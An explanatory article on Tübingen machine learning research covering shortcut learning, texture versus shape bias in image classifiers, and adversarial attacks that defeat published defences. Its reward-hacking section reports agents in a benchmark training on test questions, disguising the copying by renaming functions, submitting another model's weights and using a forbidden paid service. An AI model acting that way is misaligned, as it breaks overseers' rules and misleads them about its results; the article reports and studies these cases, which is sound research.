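# Research in Tübingen on robustness, shortcut learning, interpretability and causal representation learning

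## What is shortcut learning, and who in Tübingen studied it?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine learning model to solve a task using a rule that nobody intended. The rule works on the training examples and on test examples of the same kind, so the model does well on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, but fails when conditions change. For example, an image classifier trained on photos that show cows almost only on pasture may rely on the grass and miss a cow on a beach.

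Machine learning groups in Tübingen, a university town in south-western Germany, have studied this problem and several related ones since the late 2010s. They have asked whether image classifiers rely on an object's shape or its surface texture, whether defences against deliberately altered inputs withstand a determined attack, how much popular explanations of neural networks explain, and whether models that represent causes would handle change better. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, an idea that connects much of this work.

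### Who did the work

Most of the researchers belong to one or more of four institutions. The University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a public research institute, together run the Tübingen AI Center, which has 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is the newest of the four and is named after a European network of machine learning researchers.

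Cyber Valley is the regional consortium around them. The state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart and several companies founded it in 2016. The university and the Max Planck Institute therefore belong to it, while the AI Center and the ELLIS Institute are separate organisations that work alongside it. The consortium does not fund every paper by its members. In their 2019 paper on texture bias, for example, Geirhos and his co-authors thanked the German Research Foundation, a Max Planck graduate school and IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research.

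Matthias Bethge is a professor at the university and a director of the AI Center. His lab now studies systems that keep learning after deployment. Felix Wichmann, who studies human vision, was at the university in 2020, along with Wieland Brendel and Robert Geirhos, then a graduate student in Wichmann's laboratory. Brendel has since moved to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where he leads a group on robust machine learning. Matthias Hein is a professor of machine learning at the university, and his group builds tests of robustness against attack. Bernhard Schölkopf, the central figure in the research on causality, is at the Max Planck Institute, co-directs the AI Center and is scientific director of the ELLIS Institute.

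### Tests, shifts and adversarial examples

The usual way to test a model is to collect a large set of examples, shuffle it, train on one part and test on the rest. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same probability distribution. Statisticians call such a test i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". It can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on an accidental regularity, because shuffling puts the same regularity in both parts.

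Outside the laboratory, a model's training data and the data it later processes seldom have the same distribution. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a car may drive in snow for the first time. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift, and they call the later data out-of-distribution (o.o.d.).

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change to an image can be too small for people to see. Geirhos and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as each model's worst-case out-of-distribution test. They argue that the attacks work partly by disturbing shortcuts, in this case faint patterns that predict the class very well in the training data but that humans never use.

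### Four nested sets of decision rules

Every classifier applies a decision rule, which maps inputs to answers. Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into four nested sets. The first contains all rules, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that give correct answers on the training data. The third contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test; rules in the second set that fail this test are overfitted. The fourth contains the intended solution, which also works on o.o.d. data. A shortcut is a rule in the third set but not the fourth, so it passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. tests that the intended rule would pass.

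Their worked example is a small network, with three fully connected layers, trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star appears at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right, so the horizontal and vertical positions together determine the class, though neither does alone. The network accurately classified new pictures with the same layout. But it had learned to use the objects' positions rather than their shapes, so when position no longer predicted the class, its accuracy fell to chance, which is 50% for two equally common classes.

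At least two other rules would have passed the i.i.d. test. One uses shape, as people do. Another counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The table shows how each rule would perform if a tester changed one thing at a time.

| Rule for answering "star" | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Position randomised | Size randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails | fails |
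| The picture matches a memorised star | works | fails | fails | fails |
| There are many white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| The object is top right or bottom left | works | works | fails | works |
| The object has the shape of a star | works | works | works | works |

An o.o.d. test exposes only the shortcuts that its change disrupts. A test that randomised only size, for example, would not have exposed the location rule. So passing one o.o.d. test is weaker evidence that a model learned the intended rule than failing is evidence that it didn't.

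The same thing happened in medicine, in a case that John Zech and colleagues published in 2018 and the Tübingen authors made well known. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, with near-perfect accuracy, from signs such as a metal token that staff at one hospital placed on the scan. Suppose that a third of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia, but only one in a hundred from another. A model that detects only the hospital can then rank the pooled scans by likelihood of pneumonia rather well. But it gives every patient within a hospital the same score, so to the extent that a model works this way, it is useless to a doctor, even at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

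Animals also learn shortcuts. Rats in one experiment used the smell of paint to find their way through a maze. They had seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. This apparent ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell.

### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues name two sources of shortcuts, and the first is regularities in the data that a network can exploit. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network trained on ordinary cow photographs can use grass to recognise cows. One network labelled a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. More data of the same sort does not help much, because it contains the same regularities.

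The second source is discriminative learning, the standard way to train a classifier, which lets a network use any feature that separates the classes. If skin texture is enough to separate cats from elephants, the network can rely on texture without learning what a whole cat looks like, and it will then label a cat-shaped picture with elephant skin as an elephant. In extreme cases, networks have relied on a single predictive pixel and ignored the rest of the image. A generative model, which learns to produce data like the examples, has to capture far more of their variation, but according to the paper this does not by itself lead to good out-of-distribution performance.

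Such networks can generalise, but they apply a learned rule to new inputs in a way no one wanted. For example, standard classifiers label certain abstract striped patterns "guitar" with high confidence, although their training data contained nothing like these patterns.

Since several rules usually fit the data, something has to tip the balance between them. That something is the inductive bias, the sum of the assumptions built into a model and its training. It has four components:

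- *Architecture.* A convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters all across an image, has difficulty using location. It would have avoided the star-and-moon shortcut by design.
- *Training data.* Changing the data can block a particular shortcut, and researchers have done this for texture.
- *Loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, encourages a network to stop once it has found one simple predictor.
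- *Optimisation*, the procedure that adjusts the network. The common methods lean towards simple functions. A high learning rate, meaning large adjustments, favours simple patterns that many examples share, while a low one makes it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" concludes that networks always learn the easiest solution available. This is less informative than it sounds, because unless someone can measure ease beforehand, "easiest" just means whichever solution the network learned. The paper partly acknowledges this problem when it calls for work to disentangle the four components, and it says that strong claims about how architecture and training method interact are possible only in simple cases.

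### How to look for them

The first piece of advice from Geirhos and colleagues is to interpret results using a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", under which nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its score. The name refers to the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who told students of animal behaviour in 1903 not to invoke a higher mental process where a lower one would explain what they saw. A score on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, does not necessarily measure object recognition.

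One way to answer it is to test a baseline that cannot have the ability. If the baseline scores nearly as well as the full system, the benchmark can mostly be solved without that ability. Some such baselines have done surprisingly well. Systems have answered questions about films without access to the film, and the language model BERT could beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not".

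"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" also recommends making o.o.d. tests routine and sets three conditions for a good one: a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined intended solution (which rules out, say, asking a photograph classifier to label white noise), and a task that most current models struggle with. The third condition helps people with limited time find weaknesses, but a tester who selects tests for their difficulty cannot use the failure rate to say how often models fail in ordinary use. Such tests also become less useful over time. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense language puzzles designed to exclude shortcuts, turned out to contain more of them than expected once language models began to do suspiciously well.

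### Intended by whom?

The weak point of the definition is the word "intended". Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. Location would be the right rule for stars and moons if someone wanted a machine that sorts pictures by where the object sits. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that human practice is not always the standard, since in medicine one may want a model that does better than people, perhaps by using signs that people overlook.

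Whether a strategy counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the model is for. The term is still meaningful if somebody states that purpose and picks the test conditions before looking at the results. Whether a pneumonia model works at a new hospital, for example, is then a question of fact. The danger is looking at the results first and then calling any strategy a shortcut because it differs from the human one. For complicated tasks, the authors think it is mostly impossible to write down the intended rule, which is why people train models on examples, so the term will remain somewhat imprecise.

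### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical reward instead of labelled examples. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing the task, and the 2020 paper counts it as shortcut learning too. Its example is a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could not lose.

Several newer groups in Tübingen study such behaviour in language models. At the ELLIS Institute, Maksym Andriushchenko's group works on the alignment of autonomous agents, Jonas Geiping's group on safety and efficiency, and Sahar Abdelnabi's group on secure and cooperative agents. Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi arrived in autumn 2025, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*.

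Andriushchenko and Bethge co-authored *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a large test in which AI agents engaged in reward hacking without being prompted to. The agents, language models that plan, write and run code over many steps, had to post-train other models, which means turning a base language model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, a single high-end graphics processor, open internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the evaluation script, or starting from any other model. A second AI agent inspected the code of each run, and any run it flagged received only the score of the untrained base model.

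The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the makers' own post-trained versions. Agents could beat the makers on narrow targets. For example, one agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling (writing correct commands to other software), while Google's own version reached 67%.

Rank and colleagues also put a few worked examples into the base models' prompts, without any training, and the average rose to 18.1%. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and the examples fix some of that. The best agent scored 5.1 points higher than this baseline, and practically all of that lead comes from function calling, where the agent scored 75.9% and the prompted base models 1.7%. Function calling has a weight of 0.0746 in the average, so this difference adds 5.5 points to the agent's lead.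 The other six benchmarks together reduce the lead by about half a point.

Some agents cheated. An audit of a later batch raised 23 flags for contamination, meaning the use of test material in training, across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these flags in 84 runs, including eight on a single programming benchmark. It copied test problems into its training data as "synthetic" examples and in one case renamed the functions in them, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to disguise the copying. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. After its own training runs produced unusable results, Kimi K2.5 submitted the makers' finished model instead.

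A model trained on the test questions has not passed an i.i.d. test, because it has already seen the questions. In the 2020 taxonomy's terms, it may only have overfitted, which the contaminated test would hide. It was the agent that took a shortcut, by raising the small model's score when its task was to improve the model. The agents also had the rules in writing, whereas the star-and-moon network could not have learned from its training pictures which rule its makers wanted.

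It is less clear why the agents broke the rules, and the cases probably do not share one cause. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid interface. At around hour seven, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. The researchers suspect that the instruction was no longer in the text the model could process. The same agent repeatedly trained on test questions for function calling, but this may have been an honest mistake, because the public dataset stored those questions in a file labelled "train". Neither explanation fits the renamed functions. All of these cases are called "reward hacking", but a fix for one, such as repeating the rules at intervals, may not fix the others.

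Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking because their best agent, Opus 4.6, also broke the rules most often. The evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and was never flagged, several weaker agents ran each task only once while Opus 4.6 ran it three times, and the automated judge can both miss violations and flag runs that broke no rules. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, draws the more cautious conclusion that such agents need secure confinement and oversight.

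Others have since built on the result. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) cites it as the reason for strict rules on which data an agent may use, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks to measure how often agents take them. The broadest evidence on the trend comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which covers five suites of agent tests. Violations generally rose from one model release to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The test set-ups differed in ways that could affect the rates, such as whether an agent could reach the network, but the fall counts against the idea that more capable agents must cheat more.

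## Do image classifiers recognise texture or shape?

Two papers from Tübingen challenged the assumption, common among researchers for most of the 2010s, that a CNN recognises a cat by combining edges into ears and legs, and these into the shape of a whole cat. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) described a network that classified photographs well even though it could not use an object's overall shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) tested whether standard networks rely on shape or texture when the two conflict.

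### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge's network, BagNet, is a modified ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers. They replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters, which combine neighbouring pixels, with 1 × 1 filters, which do not. As a result, each unit in the last layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. For every patch, the network calculates a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It then averages these scores over all patches and predicts the class with the highest average. The position of a patch does not affect the result, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

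Top-5 accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. BagNets reached 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known CNN from 2012. Geirhos and colleagues reported that accuracy was still 70.0% with 9-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

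BagNets add up the patch scores, so anyone can look up which patches decided an answer. In a typical shortcut, they often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold up a tench when they photograph it.

BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. Brendel and Bethge had more limited evidence that ordinary CNNs work this way. When they scrambled photographs in a way that kept local patterns but destroyed the layout, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older CNN, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. Parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart also contributed almost independently to VGG-16's answer, as they do in a BagNet. These parts interacted more in deeper, more accurate networks, which therefore resemble BagNets less.

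### When shape and texture disagree

To test whether CNNs rely on texture, Geirhos and colleagues first removed it, using silhouettes and edge drawings. CNNs were much worse than people at recognising these. But the networks had been trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because such images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made images that kept more of the statistics of photographs but had conflicting shape and texture cues.

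They used style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge had published in 2016. The method uses a trained CNN to describe two images in different ways. The description of the object photograph preserves the layout by recording which features the network detects at each position. The description of the texture image records how strongly pairs of features occur together across the whole image, which discards the layout. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches both descriptions. One result was the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier.

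The researchers made 1,280 cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 texture images, in 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They used only source images that all four CNNs they tested had classified correctly. Across nine experiments, 97 people took part, including ten people in the main cue-conflict test. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

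If *n_s* is the number of answers that match the shape and *n_t* the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = *n_s* / (*n_s* + *n_t*).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, which became important in the later dispute.

### Training on stylised images

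Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether a CNN could learn to use shape instead. They built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained and tested on these images, reached a top-5 accuracy of 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, and they attributed the texture bias to the ImageNet data.

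Training on ordinary and stylised images together also had practical benefits. It cut the overall corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3 on ImageNet-C, a test that adds 15 kinds of simulated corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to ImageNet photographs. After fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet, the jointly trained network also improved object detection (finding and labelling objects within a scene), raising the score on a standard test from 70.7 to 75.1.

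The network trained only on stylised images had an 81% shape bias but scored 70.6 on object detection, no better than the ordinary network. Its much lower accuracy on ordinary photographs may have cancelled out a benefit from shape. Still, detection improved only when training included both stylised images and ordinary photographs.

People often cite this study as evidence that CNNs prefer texture when texture and shape conflict, that they rely on texture to recognise ordinary photographs, and that shape bias makes a network robust. The cue-conflict test addresses only the first claim directly. A network could follow texture when the two cues conflict and still recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph by its shape when the fur is blurred.

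### Does shape bias make networks robust?

Stylising the training images makes texture useless, but it also makes the images more varied, and variety alone might improve robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet classes, adding different kinds of altered image to the ordinary photographs. One kind was edge maps, which are outlines without texture. The table gives the results on 100 cue-conflict images and on photographs with ImageNet-C corruptions, with shape bias calculated from the counts.

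| Images added to ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

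Training on edge maps raised a network's shape bias from 22% to 75%, but its accuracy on corrupted photographs fell slightly. The most robust network had a shape bias of 63%. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles produce the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They treat the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs because it gave more shape answers, although the stylised-photograph network scores higher on the shape-bias formula. Their conclusion holds on either measure. The cue-conflict sample is small, but they extended the findings to 200 classes and to larger networks.

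Shape bias can also reduce accuracy. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard CNN with a shape-biased version, retraining only the last layer of each for the task. The shape-biased version was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds, many of which differ more in coat than in outline.

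### How training produces texture bias

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. Networks were trained directly on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, to classify by shape in some runs and by texture in others. They learned shape at least as easily as texture. The cleanest test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that shape and texture differed only in scale.

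The researchers traced much of the bias to data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. This often removes the object's outline but leaves its texture. Training on only the centre of each photograph raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, without any stylised images. Accuracy on human-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

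Hermann and colleagues also found that the later layers of a CNN contain more information about shape than its answers reflect. Mummadi and colleagues found something similar. When they used stylised images to adjust only the settings that rescale a network's features, the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130. The network had already learned features that respond to shape, but they had little influence on its answers. "Texture bias" is therefore better understood as a result of a particular dataset and training recipe than as a property of CNNs in general.

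### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, went further and disputed the cue-conflict test itself. They named three flaws:

- The "texture" in the images also includes colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it more area than the shape.
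- The human participants answered by clicking on icons, which show outlines and may have nudged them towards shape.

They instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into tiles and shuffling them, using nine tiles for global shape and 36 for local shape. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, with written class names instead of icons. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained. The models in its last two rows are vision transformers, a newer architecture in which all parts of an image can exchange information directly. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

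| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that modern training reduces this reliance. They also found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

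This design tests which cues a model relies on in ordinary photographs, which a cue-conflict test cannot do. But the size of each drop also depends on how much information the alteration destroys. The researchers found that shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the original edge structure, whereas the smoothing filter left about half of the texture. Shuffling also disturbs texture. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so almost every 33-pixel patch in a shuffled image crosses a false edge, and even a BagNet, which ignores overall shape, would have trouble. The fall to 28% therefore does not show that ResNet-50 recognises shapes in the everyday sense.

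Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a surface packed with small bottles as a "bottle texture", while Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of its parts as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies more on small-scale structure than on the arrangement of the whole object.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) criticised the formula. A model that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that gives them for 80% and 20% and so recognises both cues ten times as often. In practice, many answers match neither cue. In the tests by Hermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of images and the texture for 48.4%, so the formula ignores about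 40% of its answers. The score can also rise just because a model has become worse at recognising texture.

Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the cues. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. People cannot choose a texture they do not recognise, so the human score of 95.9% may partly reflect unclear textures as well as a preference for shape.

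Their replacement benchmark presents shape and texture cues in purer form, using ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each cue, a model's score is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct class among all the model's possible answers. The correct class earns 1 if ranked first and 1/2 if ranked second. The benchmark gives separate scores for shape and texture as well as a ratio. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this benchmark, almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

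That figure applies to 20 classes that the researchers chose because one cue is especially distinctive, and it may not hold for the other ImageNet classes. They validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape score, which is reasonable but assumes that the methods work. Measuring how well a model recognises clean cues is also different from measuring which cue it follows when cues conflict.

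### Matching the damage

In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, addressed the problem of unequal damage. They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated *J*, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. A high *J* means that the categories are easy to tell apart. Their damage index is

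1 − *J* (altered images) / *J* (original images),

which is 0 if the alteration leaves the categories as distinct as before. They then compared the effects of blurring, which weakens texture, and warping, which distorts shape, at equal values of this index. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture. This is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

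The matching may not have reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced shuffled tiles with smooth warping, and the edge-preserving filter in the earlier study's main test with ordinary blur. Even without matching, in a preliminary comparison at one fixed strength of each alteration, ResNet-50 kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under warping (72%), as did three of the other four CNNs. Blur also weakens edges, and therefore shape. In addition, two alterations that damage hand-designed features equally may not equally damage the information that a CNN uses. The researchers limit their conclusion to the alterations, models and features they tested.

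There is fairly good evidence that older ImageNet-trained CNNs tend to follow texture in cue-conflict images, though the exact percentages are less reliable. Whether they rely more on texture or shape in ordinary photographs is unsettled, and the answer so far depends on how researchers define and remove each cue.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers generally cope better than CNNs when either cue is weak. In a preliminary comparison by Jiang and colleagues, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under both blur and warping, while the CNNs kept 68% under blur and 72% under warping. But the models also differed in their training. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, a plain vision transformer did about as well without local shape as a ResNet-50 with modern training. This suggests that architecture is only part of the explanation.

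Training with language may matter more. CLIP came closest to the human results in the same tests. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all three models they tested from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, whereas tests with cue-conflict images had found no consistent preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on a smaller set of cue-conflict images, adding language to the training of image classifiers also shifted their answers towards shape.

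A model can prefer shape to texture without processing the object as a whole. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on images of different objects made from the same pieces in different arrangements. Neither shape bias nor ImageNet accuracy fully explained how well a network recognised the arrangement.

Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model, so users can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured shape biases of 53% to 74% when such models chose from a list of classes, well above ResNet-50's but below people's. Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's score between 49% and 72%. Instructions also affect people's shape bias, which was about 70% in a control experiment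 from the original study where participants were told to ignore shape. The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old.

*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on the same objects in full colour and as silhouettes. On 1,160 pictures of Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79% to 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell less, from 65% to 53%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at about 27%. Across 16 open-weight models, average accuracy fell from 41% to 6% on a set of ImageNet objects but barely changed on a set of thin objects.

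Baranwal and colleagues call the loss universal, but they report exceptions. They attribute it to dependence on texture, but a silhouette also lacks colour, background and the object's internal contours, which Geirhos and colleagues count as part of its shape. The test images were at most 200 pixels across, which may have hidden detail. Silhouettes also differ greatly from ordinary photographs, a difficulty that led the Tübingen group to make cue-conflict images.

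## Do defences against attack and explanations of networks hold up when tested?

Researchers in Tübingen also tested defences, which are meant to stop adversarial examples from fooling image classifiers, and feature visualisations, which are meant to show what a network's parts detect. Both often looked sound but failed stricter tests.

### What counts as an attack

A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Suppose it correctly assigns an image *x* to class *c*. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as any valid image *z* that lies within a distance ε of *x* and that the classifier assigns to a different class. The most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may then change every pixel, but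 none by more than ε. An attack searches for such an image by solving

maximise *L*(*z*, *c*) over all valid images *z* with |*z_i* − *x_i*| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*,

where the loss *L* is a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the answer *c*.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and repeats.

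Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right however the image is changed within the permitted limits. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers report the share that the classifier gets right under the attacks they ran. That figure is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

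PGD fails if the gradient is useless, and a defence can make it useless without removing any adversarial examples. The cross-entropy loss, for example, is −log *p_c*, where *p_c* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, with weight *p_c* − 1 for the correct class and *p_i* for every other class *i*. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, *p_c* is nearly 1 and all the weights are nearly 0. The computer rounds them to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's answers.

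Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, trained a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one and then removed the softening at test time, which scaled up the scores. The success rate of gradient-based attacks dropped from almost 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to almost 100% when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner ran the attacks on the raw scores instead.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients and needs only the model's final answer. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the original photograph. At each step it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the photograph the same, then a small move closer. It keeps the result only if the model still gets it wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves succeed,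 it takes smaller ones, and it stops when it can get no closer.

The attack is slow, needing about 1.2 million predictions per image on ResNet-50, compared with a few dozen passes through the network for DeepFool, a fast gradient-based attack. But the changes it found were nearly as small as DeepFool's, and hiding a network's gradients made little difference to it. Judging by the median squared distances in the paper, the changes it needed to fool distilled networks were about 8% larger than for ordinary ones on handwritten digits, and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. So distillation had added little robustness. The attack also fooled two commercial services that recognise brands and celebrities, though usually with larger changes, some slightly visible.

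### Attacks designed for one defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommended a stricter test, the adaptive attack, which it defined as an attack built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by their own makers. To check whether these evaluations were good enough, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and they got around all of them.

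One of these, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point doesn't show how the loss behaves nearby. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, and reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel values. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40%, so the extra defence had made the network easier to attack.

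Another defence was designed to detect attacked images by adding noise and checking whether the class scores shifted more than usual. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues built attacked images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also accounted for the noise, the defence detected none of the attacks.

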